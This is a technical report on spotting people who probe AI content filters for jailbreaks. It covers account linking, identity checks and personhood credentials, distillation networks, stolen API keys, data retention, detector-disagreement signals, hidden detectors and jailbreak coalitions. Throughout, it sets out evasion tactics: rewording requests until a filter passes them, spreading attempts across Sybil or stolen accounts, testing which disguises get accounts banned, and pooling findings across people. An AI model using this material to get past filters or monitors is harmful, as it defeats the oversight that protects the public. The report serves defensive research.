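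Software that treats the traces as independent would greatly overestimate the odds that an account with both belongs to the operator. If the provider has 100 million accounts, the chance that a stranger's account shares the campus network is about 1 in 12,500, and the chance that it shares the card is about 1 in 2.6 million. Multiplying the likelihood ratios would give odds of about 1,300 to 1, but the true odds are 4 to 39, or about 1 to 10. The calculation fails because everyone who uses the department's card is also on the campus network, so the network adds no information once the provider knows about the card.

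A false link can also make harmless accounts look suspicious by combining their flags. Suppose each of the 39 colleagues sends 20 requests a week, and the filter wrongly flags 2% of them. None would stand out alone, but together they would collect about 16 flags a week. If the provider allowed the whole group only ten flags, it would close every account within days, even if the operator had stopped probing.

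A provider can reduce this risk by checking which other accounts share a trace. A card that pays for 44 accounts with different subjects and working hours probably belongs to an institution. The provider can also use a link only to decide which conversations to read together, and keep the flag counts separate until the contents justify combining them. The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built groups similar conversations for reading in the same way. Blacklight, an image defence, compares requests from all users, so it doesn't matter who owns which account, but it works best on near-copies.

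### Checking identity

In an identity check, the provider relies on the records of a phone company, bank or government that has already dealt with the person. That institution serves as the authority that Douceur's argument requires. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the common checks and found weaknesses in all of them. This report adds the row on organisations to that paper's list.

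| Check | What an operator needs for each account | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Another number | Virtual numbers are easy to obtain, and companies can use numbers to track people |
| Payment card | Another card | Virtual cards can satisfy the check, and some honest users have no card |
| Identity document, often with a selfie | Another person's document | AI can fake the pictures, and someone has to store sensitive data |
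| Organisation's registration | Another registered organisation | One registration covers many users, and students and some freelancers have none |

Adler and colleagues concluded that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys are not scarce enough to prove that two accounts belong to different people. These checks still raise the price of an account, which may stop a curious amateur. But added costs burden some users more than others. A subscription fee, for instance, affects people on low incomes most and does little to deter an operator who expects a large profit.

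Document checks can stop more operators, but they collect far more information than the task requires. To enforce a limit of one account per person, a provider only needs to know whether two accounts have the same owner, not the owner's name, date of birth or face.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials as a way to separate these questions. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder prove to be a real person, and a different person from the issuer's other holders, without revealing anything else. It would work as follows:

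1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office that offers one credential for each tax number. The issuer checks that the person has not received one before.
2. The person's phone stores the credential.
3. When the person opens an account, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving a statement without revealing anything beyond its truth.
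4. The AI provider receives a pseudonym for that person. The pseudonym stays the same if the person returns, but every other company receives a different one.

The provider can then enforce a limit per person and recognise someone it has banned, without learning who that person is. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials. Companies can't track someone across services by matching pseudonyms, even if they cooperate with the issuer.

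Allowing only one account per credential could make accounts much more expensive. In the earlier example, an attack used up 19,800 accounts at $5 each. If a provider accepted credentials from four issuers and allowed one account per credential, one person could open at most four accounts, so the attacker would need credentials from 4,950 people.

Some people might lend or sell their credentials, and thieves could steal others. Adler and colleagues therefore require credentials to expire or holders to verify themselves again periodically, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Credentials also wouldn't stop several real people from pooling what they learn about a filter.

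The privacy protection also makes it harder for providers to work together, because each company sees a different pseudonym and can't use the credential to warn another about a banned user. Wrongful bans would be more serious too, since the banned person could no longer start again with a new account. A provider that adopts personhood credentials would therefore need better evidence before it bans anyone.

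### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Neither company checks everyone's identity in this way. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may require identity verification, business verification or both before it grants access to certain products and models. Individuals must provide an original government photo ID and, if OpenAI asks, a selfie. Businesses must provide their legal name and address, and may have to submit a tax or registration number and official documents. Those who fail verification can keep using the products and models they already had. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for a government ID, and makes no exceptions when it does.

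OpenAI's most important rule against Sybil accounts is that each person can verify only one account or organisation. The rule was looser in April 2025, when an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). An operator could then have used a single passport to verify about four organisations a year. Douceur described this weakness in tests that happen at different times, since the same resource can be reused. The current rule removes the weakness for verified accounts.

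Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar requirements for a few uses, including access to certain capabilities. Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images, but Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. The page mentions no limit of one account per person. Verification makes an operator easier to trace even without such a limit, but one person could in principle use the same passport to open many accounts.

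Both companies require the physical document and reject scans and digital IDs. This makes copying harder, but the provider still sees only an image. The checks probably raise the price of access to the most capable models more than the price of an ordinary account.

### The networks that copied Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) provides the best public evidence of how many accounts one operator can run. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 700 per account. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

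The figures come from Anthropic alone. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a related complaint, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

The companies were copying rather than probing a filter. They mostly wanted good answers to permitted questions, so most of their requests had no reason to trigger a filter. The figures therefore don't show how many accounts anyone uses to search for jailbreaks, but they do show that an operator can obtain a very large number of accounts. Anthropic found a single network running more than 20,000 at once, so the 19,800 in the earlier example is a realistic number.

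That network belonged to a proxy service, a business that resells access to AI models. Such services spread their traffic across Anthropic's own platform and cloud companies' platforms, and they replace any account that Anthropic bans. A reseller can also afford more accounts than a lone attacker because its customers cover the cost.

Anthropic connected the accounts using the kinds of traces that clustering uses. Accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, followed identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and several routes to Claude.

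Prompt content was useful mainly in bulk. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as thousands of ordinary customers might. It became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. But a popular app might send many variations of one prompt too, so Anthropic needed the other traces to show that the accounts belonged together.

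A provider that links all of a reseller's accounts to one business still doesn't know who wrote the requests, and could be wrong to treat them as one person's work. The network of 20,000 accounts mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, which made the copying harder to detect.

After these discoveries, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which operators had exploited most often. Legitimate users of these accounts, including the students and researchers most likely to send borderline requests, now face more checks because other people imitated them.

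### Stolen and resold access

Account linking and identity checks both assume that the account holder is the person using the account. Theft and illegal resale break that assumption. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC linked attackers' lower costs to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other software use a model.

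The NCSC did not estimate how much of the rise involved resellers. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers don't need an account with an AI provider at all, so no account-level method can detect them. With stolen or resold access, the provider does have a record, but it may lead to the wrong person:

| Situation | Who sends the requests | Whose details the provider has | Who suffers from a ban |
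|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil accounts | One operator | Invented people, or people whose details the operator borrowed | The operator, until the next account |
| Stolen access | The owner and the thief | The owner | Mostly the owner |
| Resold access | The reseller's customers | The reseller, or people it impersonates | All the customers on that account |

Anthropic has seen people misuse credentials they stole from its business customers. These are often keys, secret codes that a company's software uses to sign in. A stolen key gives a thief the victim's verified identity, good payment record and clean history. Stricter checks on new accounts can therefore make existing accounts more attractive to thieves. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* similarly notes that certificates protect a system only if the authority that issues them discovers and cancels lost or stolen ones.

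The best way to spot a stolen key is to compare its current use with the account's own past. Suppose a bank normally uses its key to send 5,000 requests a day about loan documents, all during office hours. One night, someone starts using the key to ask for help examining another company's servers. A penetration tester could have sent any of the new requests, so a filter that judges them one at a time may allow them. The change in subject and hours suggests theft, although the bank might instead have hired a security team that works at night. Only the bank can easily find out, so a provider that suspects theft should contact the customer before attributing the requests to it.

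### Why linking needs stored data

A provider can make these comparisons only if it has kept the earlier traffic. Before June 2026, some organisations used Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic analysed each request and then discarded it. A provider that does this can block a harmful request but can't later discover that three accounts sent parts of the same series.

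Anthropic ended the arrangement for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June, the company keeps requests to and answers from Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for 30 days. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

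Keeping data for only 30 days limits what Anthropic can find. If an operator made one attempt a day for 300 days, the store would hold at most 30 of those attempts at any time, apart from any that Anthropic kept because they were flagged. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic had argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that period should be 30 days. A longer period would reveal slower attacks but would also expose more private conversations if someone broke into the store.

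Business customers objected strongly. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the new rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and offered no way to opt out. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models. Many understood the security argument, but if Anthropic stored their data, they had to notify their own customers, change contracts and meet strict rules on who may see confidential material.

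In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic accepted that its policy "carries real costs for us with customers" but defended it as a way to study and stop jailbreaks. The company earns most of its revenue from businesses, so it had a strong reason to look for a compromise.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced the compromise on 1 September 2026, in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or EFS, is the customer-storage scheme that arrived with Fable 5.1. It works as follows:

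1. The customer stores its requests and answers in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse and for signs of stolen credentials.
3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they send an alert to the customer.
4. The customer's staff investigate. No Anthropic employee reads the conversations.

More than 100 customers helped design the scheme. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

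Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS reached public beta in late November. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that it was available on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and that support for Microsoft's platform would follow. Each alert comes as a "Safety Case" that contains no requests or answers, so the customer's staff have to look those up in their own records.

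During the transition, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models for internal applications with zero data retention. The live filters still apply to these customers, but until they move to EFS, Anthropic has no stored history to search for patterns. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. Non-enterprise subscribers remain under the June policy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

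EFS works well against stolen credentials because the customer can check whether its own staff sent the requests and cancel the key if they did not. The customer can also clear up many false links, since a university, unlike the provider, knows which department owns a card. Insider misuse is harder to deal with if the insider, or a friend, reviews the alerts.

The scheme may be less effective against an operator who spreads requests over several customers' accounts. Each customer stores only its own traffic, and on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its own systems. In its announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts" but doesn't explain whether the automated systems compare one customer's traffic with another's. If they don't, and a thief uses keys from five companies, each company would see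 only part of the activity.

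## Disagreement between detectors as a sign of intent

A provider that sees only part of an operator's traffic can still learn more from each request by scoring it with two detectors that work differently. An innocent borderline request, such as a question about how a poison acts on the nerves, should get a middling score from any good detector because its content is near the boundary. If someone rewords a request until one filter lets it through, that filter's score drops, but a second detector whose results the sender has never seen may still give the request a high score.

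Detector disagreement occurs when two filters that normally agree score the same request very differently. It might distinguish between users who have similar flag counts. For example, a penetration tester who describes her work openly should have requests that score high on both filters, so they would show no disagreement however many were flagged.

### The gap and a worked example

Simply subtracting one score from the other would mislead, because two detectors rarely use their scales in the same way. A better measure compares the second score with the one that the first score predicts:

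gap = s₂ − m(s₁)

Here s₁ is the score from the filter users encounter, and s₂ is the score from the hidden detector. The provider calculates m(s₁) from past traffic as the average hidden score of ordinary requests with the same s₁. A large positive gap means that the hidden detector rates the request as much more suspicious than ordinary requests with the same filter score.

In this invented example, the filter blocks anything scoring above 0.5, and m(s₁) = 0.05 + 0.9 × s₁. One account belongs to a prober rewording a single request, and the other to a toxicology student asking six different questions.

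| Request | Prober: filter | Prober: hidden | Prober: gap | Student: filter | Student: hidden | Student: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

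The student has four flags and the prober three, so counting flags would make the student look more suspicious. But the average gap is 0.01 for the student and 0.30 for the prober. Over the six versions, the prober's filter score falls by 0.60 while the hidden score falls by only 0.05, which suggests that the changes removed what the filter reacts to without changing the substance.

Disagreement between detectors could help with the rewording problem, because a gap between their scores can reveal a disguise that works on only one of them. A user who honestly narrows a request should lower both scores, since the new version asks for less. But an invented contract or a false research purpose could also lower both if both detectors take the stated purpose into account, and the gap would not reveal that lie.

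### Feature squeezing

The method has its roots in image recognition. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, looked for adversarial examples by running a classifier twice, on the picture as it arrived and on a simplified copy. Some copies had fewer shades per pixel, in one case only black and white. In others, each pixel took the median value of its neighbourhood. An ordinary picture usually keeps its label after this treatment, but the tiny changes an attacker has made tend to disappear. The measure was

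score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

where g(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities for the possible labels, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences. The score runs from 0, when the two lists are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different label each time. Different simplifications undo different attacks, so Xu and colleagues used several and kept the largest score. They set the threshold from ordinary pictures alone, aiming for at most 5% false alarms. The method then caught 98% of successful adversarial examples among handwritten digits and about 85% in two collections of colour pictures.

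Those attacks did not account for the defence. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that stronger ones could get past it, and a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), reports that the method works only against attackers who don't know about it. Anyone with a copy of the classifier could also easily reproduce the check by simplifying their own pictures and looking at the result.

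Xu and colleagues wrote that detection might let the operator of an online classifier "identify malicious clients", and that catching failed attempts matters because an attacker may need only one success. Malware researchers had a similar idea earlier, in a 2016 paper on using the diversity of a group of classifiers to identify evasion, cited in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020).

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a related detector for language models. The detector measures the main model's internal activity on a prompt and flags the prompt if the pattern fits neither the usual harmless requests nor the usual harmful ones. Like feature squeezing, it needs no examples of attacks to set its threshold.

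### Systems that already run two detectors

Several AI companies already have two suitable detectors. One is an activation probe, a classifier that uses little compute and takes the main model's internal numbers as input. (The name is unrelated to probing by users.) The other is a language model that reads the text.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* adds the two detectors' scores. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from jailbreak attempts, a combination of this kind stopped more attacks than either detector alone. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three were trained on the same data. This is good evidence that a probe provides partly independent information, but the correlation was measured between scores on attacks and doesn't show how many requests both detectors miss.

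Adding the two detectors' scores discards any disagreement between them. The scores are logits, which can be positive or negative, and the sum weights them 55 to 45 in the probe's favour. If both detectors give 0, the total is 0. If the probe gives −1.8 and the text classifier gives 2.2, the total is also 0, though a reviewer would want to know about the second case.

The two-stage design loses even more evidence of disagreement, because the text classifier reads only the 5.5% or so of traffic that the probe passes on. When someone finds a wording that the probe scores low, there is no second score to compare. A provider could send a random 1% of the remaining traffic to the text classifier, which would add about 17% to that classifier's work. But an account with 300 low-scoring requests would have only about three of them scored twice. It would be more useful to run the second detector over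 the stored traffic of accounts that already look suspicious for some other reason.

Google's design has the same blind spot. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, Google's main language model. The system uses the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining cases, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. The two detectors had different weaknesses. On known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. The paper doesn't report how often both missed the same attack.

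In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of detector instead of combining them. They work at Reflection AI, and their Iris Cyber Probe scores every word fragment that the company's language model, Beam, reads or writes. They divided conversations into chunks of one request, action or explanation each, and set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a calibration set.

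| | Iris Cyber Probe | Text monitor (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |

The probe's lead almost disappears on whole conversations, so its main strength is finding where the harm is. On isolated requests, the text monitors did better when false alarms had to be very rare. Alfano and colleagues also describe a disagreement in which a simulated user presents the destruction of billing data as routine offboarding. The probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3 scored it 55 out of 100, below its threshold of 63. They don't report how often the two detectors make the same mistakes.

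### What one disagreement is worth

The separate error rates still limit the possible overlap. If the Iris probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, the probe alone must have caught at least the difference, 20.4%, and at most the 27.3% that Kimi K3 missed. By the same reasoning, the probe alone flagged between 3.6% and 10.8% of harmless chunks. This kind of disagreement therefore has a likelihood ratio between 1.9 (20.4 ÷ 10.8) and 7.5 (27.3 ÷ 3.6).

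Google's figures allow the same kind of estimate, by comparing the attacks rewritten as stories with harmless security questions that resemble attacks. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) provides a third estimate, from a collection of prompts that people relabelled. They changed the label from safe to harmful in 18.7% of adversarial cases and 7.0% of others.

| First verdict harmless, second verdict harmful | Among harmful or adversarial text | Among other text | Likelihood ratio |
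|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, then Iris probe | 20% to 27% | 4% to 11% | 1.9 to 7.5 |
| Gemini probe, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% to 42% | 7% to 14% | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Original labels, then human annotators | 18.7% | 7.0% | 2.7 |

All three ratios are low. If there is one prober for every ten professionals who work near the boundary, a ratio of 2.7 raises the chance that an account is probing from 9% to 21%. The ratios count every difference in verdict, including those where the scores fall just on either side of a threshold, and a very wide gap might be more informative. They also compare types of text rather than types of user, so they can only suggest the size of the effect.

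Disagreement is also weaker evidence of harm than agreement. In the Reflection AI data, the share of chunks that both detectors flagged must have been at least nine times as high among harmful chunks as among harmless ones. The highest possible ratio for a disagreement was lower. Disagreement might add evidence that someone has disguised a request, but that person may have copied the disguise from a website and tried it once.

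### Innocent reasons for a gap

Treating disagreement as a sign of intent assumes that detectors normally agree about borderline requests, and many do not. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested detectors on benign, borderline and harmful prompts, with and without disguises. It argues that a good detector should flag borderline prompts at a moderate rate, but the specialised products it tested were mostly poor at this. Some recognised the style of a jailbreak but not the harm in a plain question. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged none of the direct requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 flagged them all. A provider that paired those two would find the largest disagreements among people who asked bluntly.

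Language can also produce a gap between detectors. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a model's internal activity. It ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 98.5% of the time on familiar material, but only about 80% of the time on Chinese translations and 78% on French ones. If the hidden detector handles French better than the filter does, a French speaker may produce gaps constantly. The problem would probably be worse for less common languages.

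Specialist vocabulary is a bigger worry, because it affects the people the signal is supposed to protect. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) found that activation probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also flagged more harmless science requests than the text classifiers did. If the text classifier were the visible filter and the probe the hidden detector, a biologist would score low on the first and high on the second, just as a prober would.

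New topics have a similar effect, since one detector may have been trained on a subject and the other not. In tests by Wang and colleagues, probes that were at least 98.8% accurate on the kind of data they were trained on detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in datasets not used in training.

A provider can correct for some of this by calculating m(s₁) separately for each language and field. A biologist's requests would then count as unusual only if they differed from those of other biologists. The provider needs enough reviewed traffic in each group, which it is least likely to have for rare languages and new topics.

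### Detectors that fail together

A disguise that fools both detectors leaves no disagreement to detect. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they make the same errors, 10% get past both, and the second detector adds nothing.

Detectors trained on the same examples can pick up the same superficial clues. Wang and colleagues found that a program that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as activation probes on familiar data, which suggests that the probes also relied on wording. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a text classifier even produced the labels used to train the probe. Giving detectors different kinds of input helps, but perhaps not much. In *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026), classifiers disagreed on 17% of samples when they used the same kind of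 input and on 22% when they used different kinds.

Evidence is mixed on whether a disguise tuned to one safeguard will fail on another. The best support comes from Alfano and colleagues, who ran the Iris probe on 1,282 attacks that had succeeded against Beam. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had produced the attacks without any feedback from the probe. The probe flagged 1,195 of them, or 93%.

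Luo and colleagues found almost the reverse. They disguised 100 harmful requests to a small Llama model, and 27 of the disguised versions worked. Their internal detector scored a successful version higher than a failed one only 22% of the time. When set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 42% of the failed versions and 15% of the successful ones. Four other ways of measuring the model's internal activity had the same weakness, so a provider that paired any two of them would often get low scores from both on the successful versions. Llama Guard, a separate classifier that reads the text, scored successes and failures about equally. This favours pairing an internal detector with a text classifier, although Llama Guard also helped decide which attacks counted as successes.

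The contrast may come from the training data. Luo and colleagues trained their detector on 2,000 prompts, while the Iris probe was trained on over a million labelled chunks, many of them from simulated attacks. If that is the reason, a hidden detector needs training on disguised requests before its disagreement is worth recording.

Older results on malware are also mixed. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) tested a group of detectors that raised an alarm only when all of them agreed. They agreed on 54% of the original malware. Agreement fell to 24% for samples altered to evade one member of the group, but only to 53% and 48% for samples altered to evade two other members. Tuning samples against one detector can therefore reduce agreement, but a provider can't rely on this happening.

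### Keeping the second detector hidden

A detector stays hidden only if nothing the user can observe depends on its score. A filter that blocks requests based on the sum of two detectors' scores exposes both, because anyone who rewords a request until it passes is tuning it against both detectors at once. By the time the request passes, both scores are low and the detectors no longer disagree.

Bans can also reveal what the detector catches, though more slowly. An operator with 50 accounts could try a different style of disguise on each and see which accounts the provider closes. The provider can make this harder by banning accounts in batches, some weeks after the requests, so the operator can't easily tell which request led to which ban.

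To keep a detector hidden, the provider has to let through some answers that the detector rates as harmful. That may be acceptable for a question about scanning a network, but it would be reckless for a request for help with a pathogen. In that case, the provider should block the answer and accept that the sender learns something from the block. Hidden detectors are therefore best suited to low-risk topics, or to later review of stored traffic, when the answers have already been sent.

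### One disagreement and a run of them

A single disagreement between detectors justifies a second look at most, because the ratios in the table are low and innocent causes, such as language and vocabulary, are common.

Several disagreements on one account can add up in the same way as other evidence. Suppose the rates from *Paved with True Intents* held for accounts, so that 18.7% of a prober's requests and 7.0% of a professional's produced a disagreement. Starting again from one prober for every ten professionals, here is the chance that an account is probing after 20 independent requests:

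| Disagreements in 20 requests | Chance that the account is probing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 8 | 98% |

The 98% is too high if the disagreements share a cause, as when someone always writes in French and the filter's French is weak.

A gap that widens over successive versions of a request is stronger evidence of intent. The versions share a language, a topic and most of their vocabulary, so anything unusual about those should affect the first version as much as the last. In the worked example, the prober's gap grew from 0.06 to 0.55, which weak French could not explain. An honest user who followed a provider's advice to leave out alarming details might also produce a widening gap, though a smaller one, if the filter depends on those details more than the hidden detector does. To tell the two apart, the provider would have to read the versions or check whether the same framing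 gets known harmful requests past the filter.

The claims in this section rest on reasoning, because there appears to be no published test of whether disagreement between detectors identifies accounts that are probing. Two recent papers come close to testing this. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), a second classifier reads a group of queries, along with the first filter's verdict on each, and decides whether the group is an attempt to probe the filter, but the paper does not test disagreement as a signal. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) compares a filter's verdicts with those of a second monitor over streams of prompts, but the researchers assembled these streams from test prompts instead of using the histories of real users.

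A company such as Anthropic could run the missing test by scoring requests from its testers and its vetted professionals with a detector new to both groups, then checking whether the gaps differ between the groups.

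## Separate attackers who share their findings

Counting flags, comparing wordings and measuring disagreement between detectors all require enough evidence on one account, or on several accounts that a provider can link. A coalition is a group of distinct people who share what they learn about a filter. Its members may never leave enough evidence on any one account or set of linkable accounts.

Unlike Sybil accounts, which share one owner, the accounts in a coalition belong to different people. Each member has their own passport, bank card and computer, so each passes an identity check honestly, and account linking has no common owner to find.

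### How pooling divides the search

Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of producing a jailbreak, the filter flags 30% of attempts, and the provider closes an account after ten flags.

| | One person, one account | One operator, 100 accounts | 100 people, one account each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at ten per account | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average flags per account | 3 | 3 | 3 |
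| Chance of finding a jailbreak | 2% | 86% | 86% |
| What a perfect identity check would find | Nothing wrong | 100 accounts with one owner | Nothing wrong |

Each member of the coalition has about three flags, as many as a penetration tester might get from ten requests. If one member succeeds, the other 99 can use the result.

A stricter limit would do little to stop the group. If the provider closed accounts at three flags, 62 of the hundred members would lose theirs within ten attempts, but most of those 62 would already have made nearly all their attempts, and the group would still make about 810 attempts in total.

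The 86% figure holds only if members don't repeat each other's attempts. A loosely organized group would repeat many of them, and if only 200 of the thousand attempts were different, the chance of success would fall to 33%. Most groups are also too small for very long searches. The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute tested took about 660,000 queries, which would require 66,000 people at ten queries each. Pooling therefore helps most with searches that take hundreds or thousands of attempts.

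Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the filters for the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. Some of the other 335 might have gone further by sharing their findings if they had found different weaknesses, but they would have gained little if they had all found the same one.

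### Jailbreak communities online

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from labels that users had given them. At least 803 accounts had posted jailbreaks, 632 of them only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active one shared 36 over 250 days.

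These figures describe a large crowd around a small core. They cover only people who posted, and there were far more readers. One Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT attracted 12,800 members in six months.

The study's "131 jailbreak communities" are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. Over 90% of them held fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones spread across seven sources and 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

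At least some attackers behaved like a deliberate coalition. Jailbreaks usually reached websites about 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord, but one family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments and found people explicitly asking others not to publish the prompts, to avoid detection. A provider that watched only public pages would have learned of this family months late.

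Discord still seems to matter in more recent evidence. *PrompTrend* (2025) traced 42.9% of first-seen jailbreaks to it. However, jailbreaks from Discord succeeded only 2.8% of the time against the models tested, whereas the five best prompts in the 2023 study succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average and the second covers only the best prompts. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that widely known universal jailbreaks still got past most models that had no separate filter. A few shared jailbreaks may therefore remain dangerous even if the typical one is nearly useless.

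More people also have a reason to look for jailbreaks when a filter blocks more uses. Anthropic argued in the same report that few people would bother, because its filters then covered only a few uses. Fable 5's filters blocked much more ordinary work, so they probably gave more people, including many with harmless requests, a reason to read such forums.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft calls a network whose members shared tools and stolen access Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into three groups. Creators built tools for abusing AI services, providers adapted and sold them, and users generated prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Members accessed the services with Microsoft customers' credentials that had been publicly exposed.

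With this division of labour, one person finds a way past the filters and another uses it to cause harm. Someone who buys a finished tool may succeed on the first try and never be flagged, while the person who built it may have been flagged hundreds of times. In this case, even those flags might have appeared on the accounts of customers whose credentials the network had stolen.

Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024 and sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court that December, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people on the group's channels speculated about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame others.

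In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. These are allegations in a civil case. Microsoft's later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, reports that seizing the domains cut off the group's revenue. It mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other cases, but no arrests or prison sentences for this one.

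The emails to the lawyers point to a weakness of coalitions. Every new member adds attempts, but also someone who might talk. If each member independently has a 1% chance per week of exposing the jailbreak by posting it, selling it to the wrong person or reporting it, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of exposure each week.

### The same wrapper on unrelated accounts

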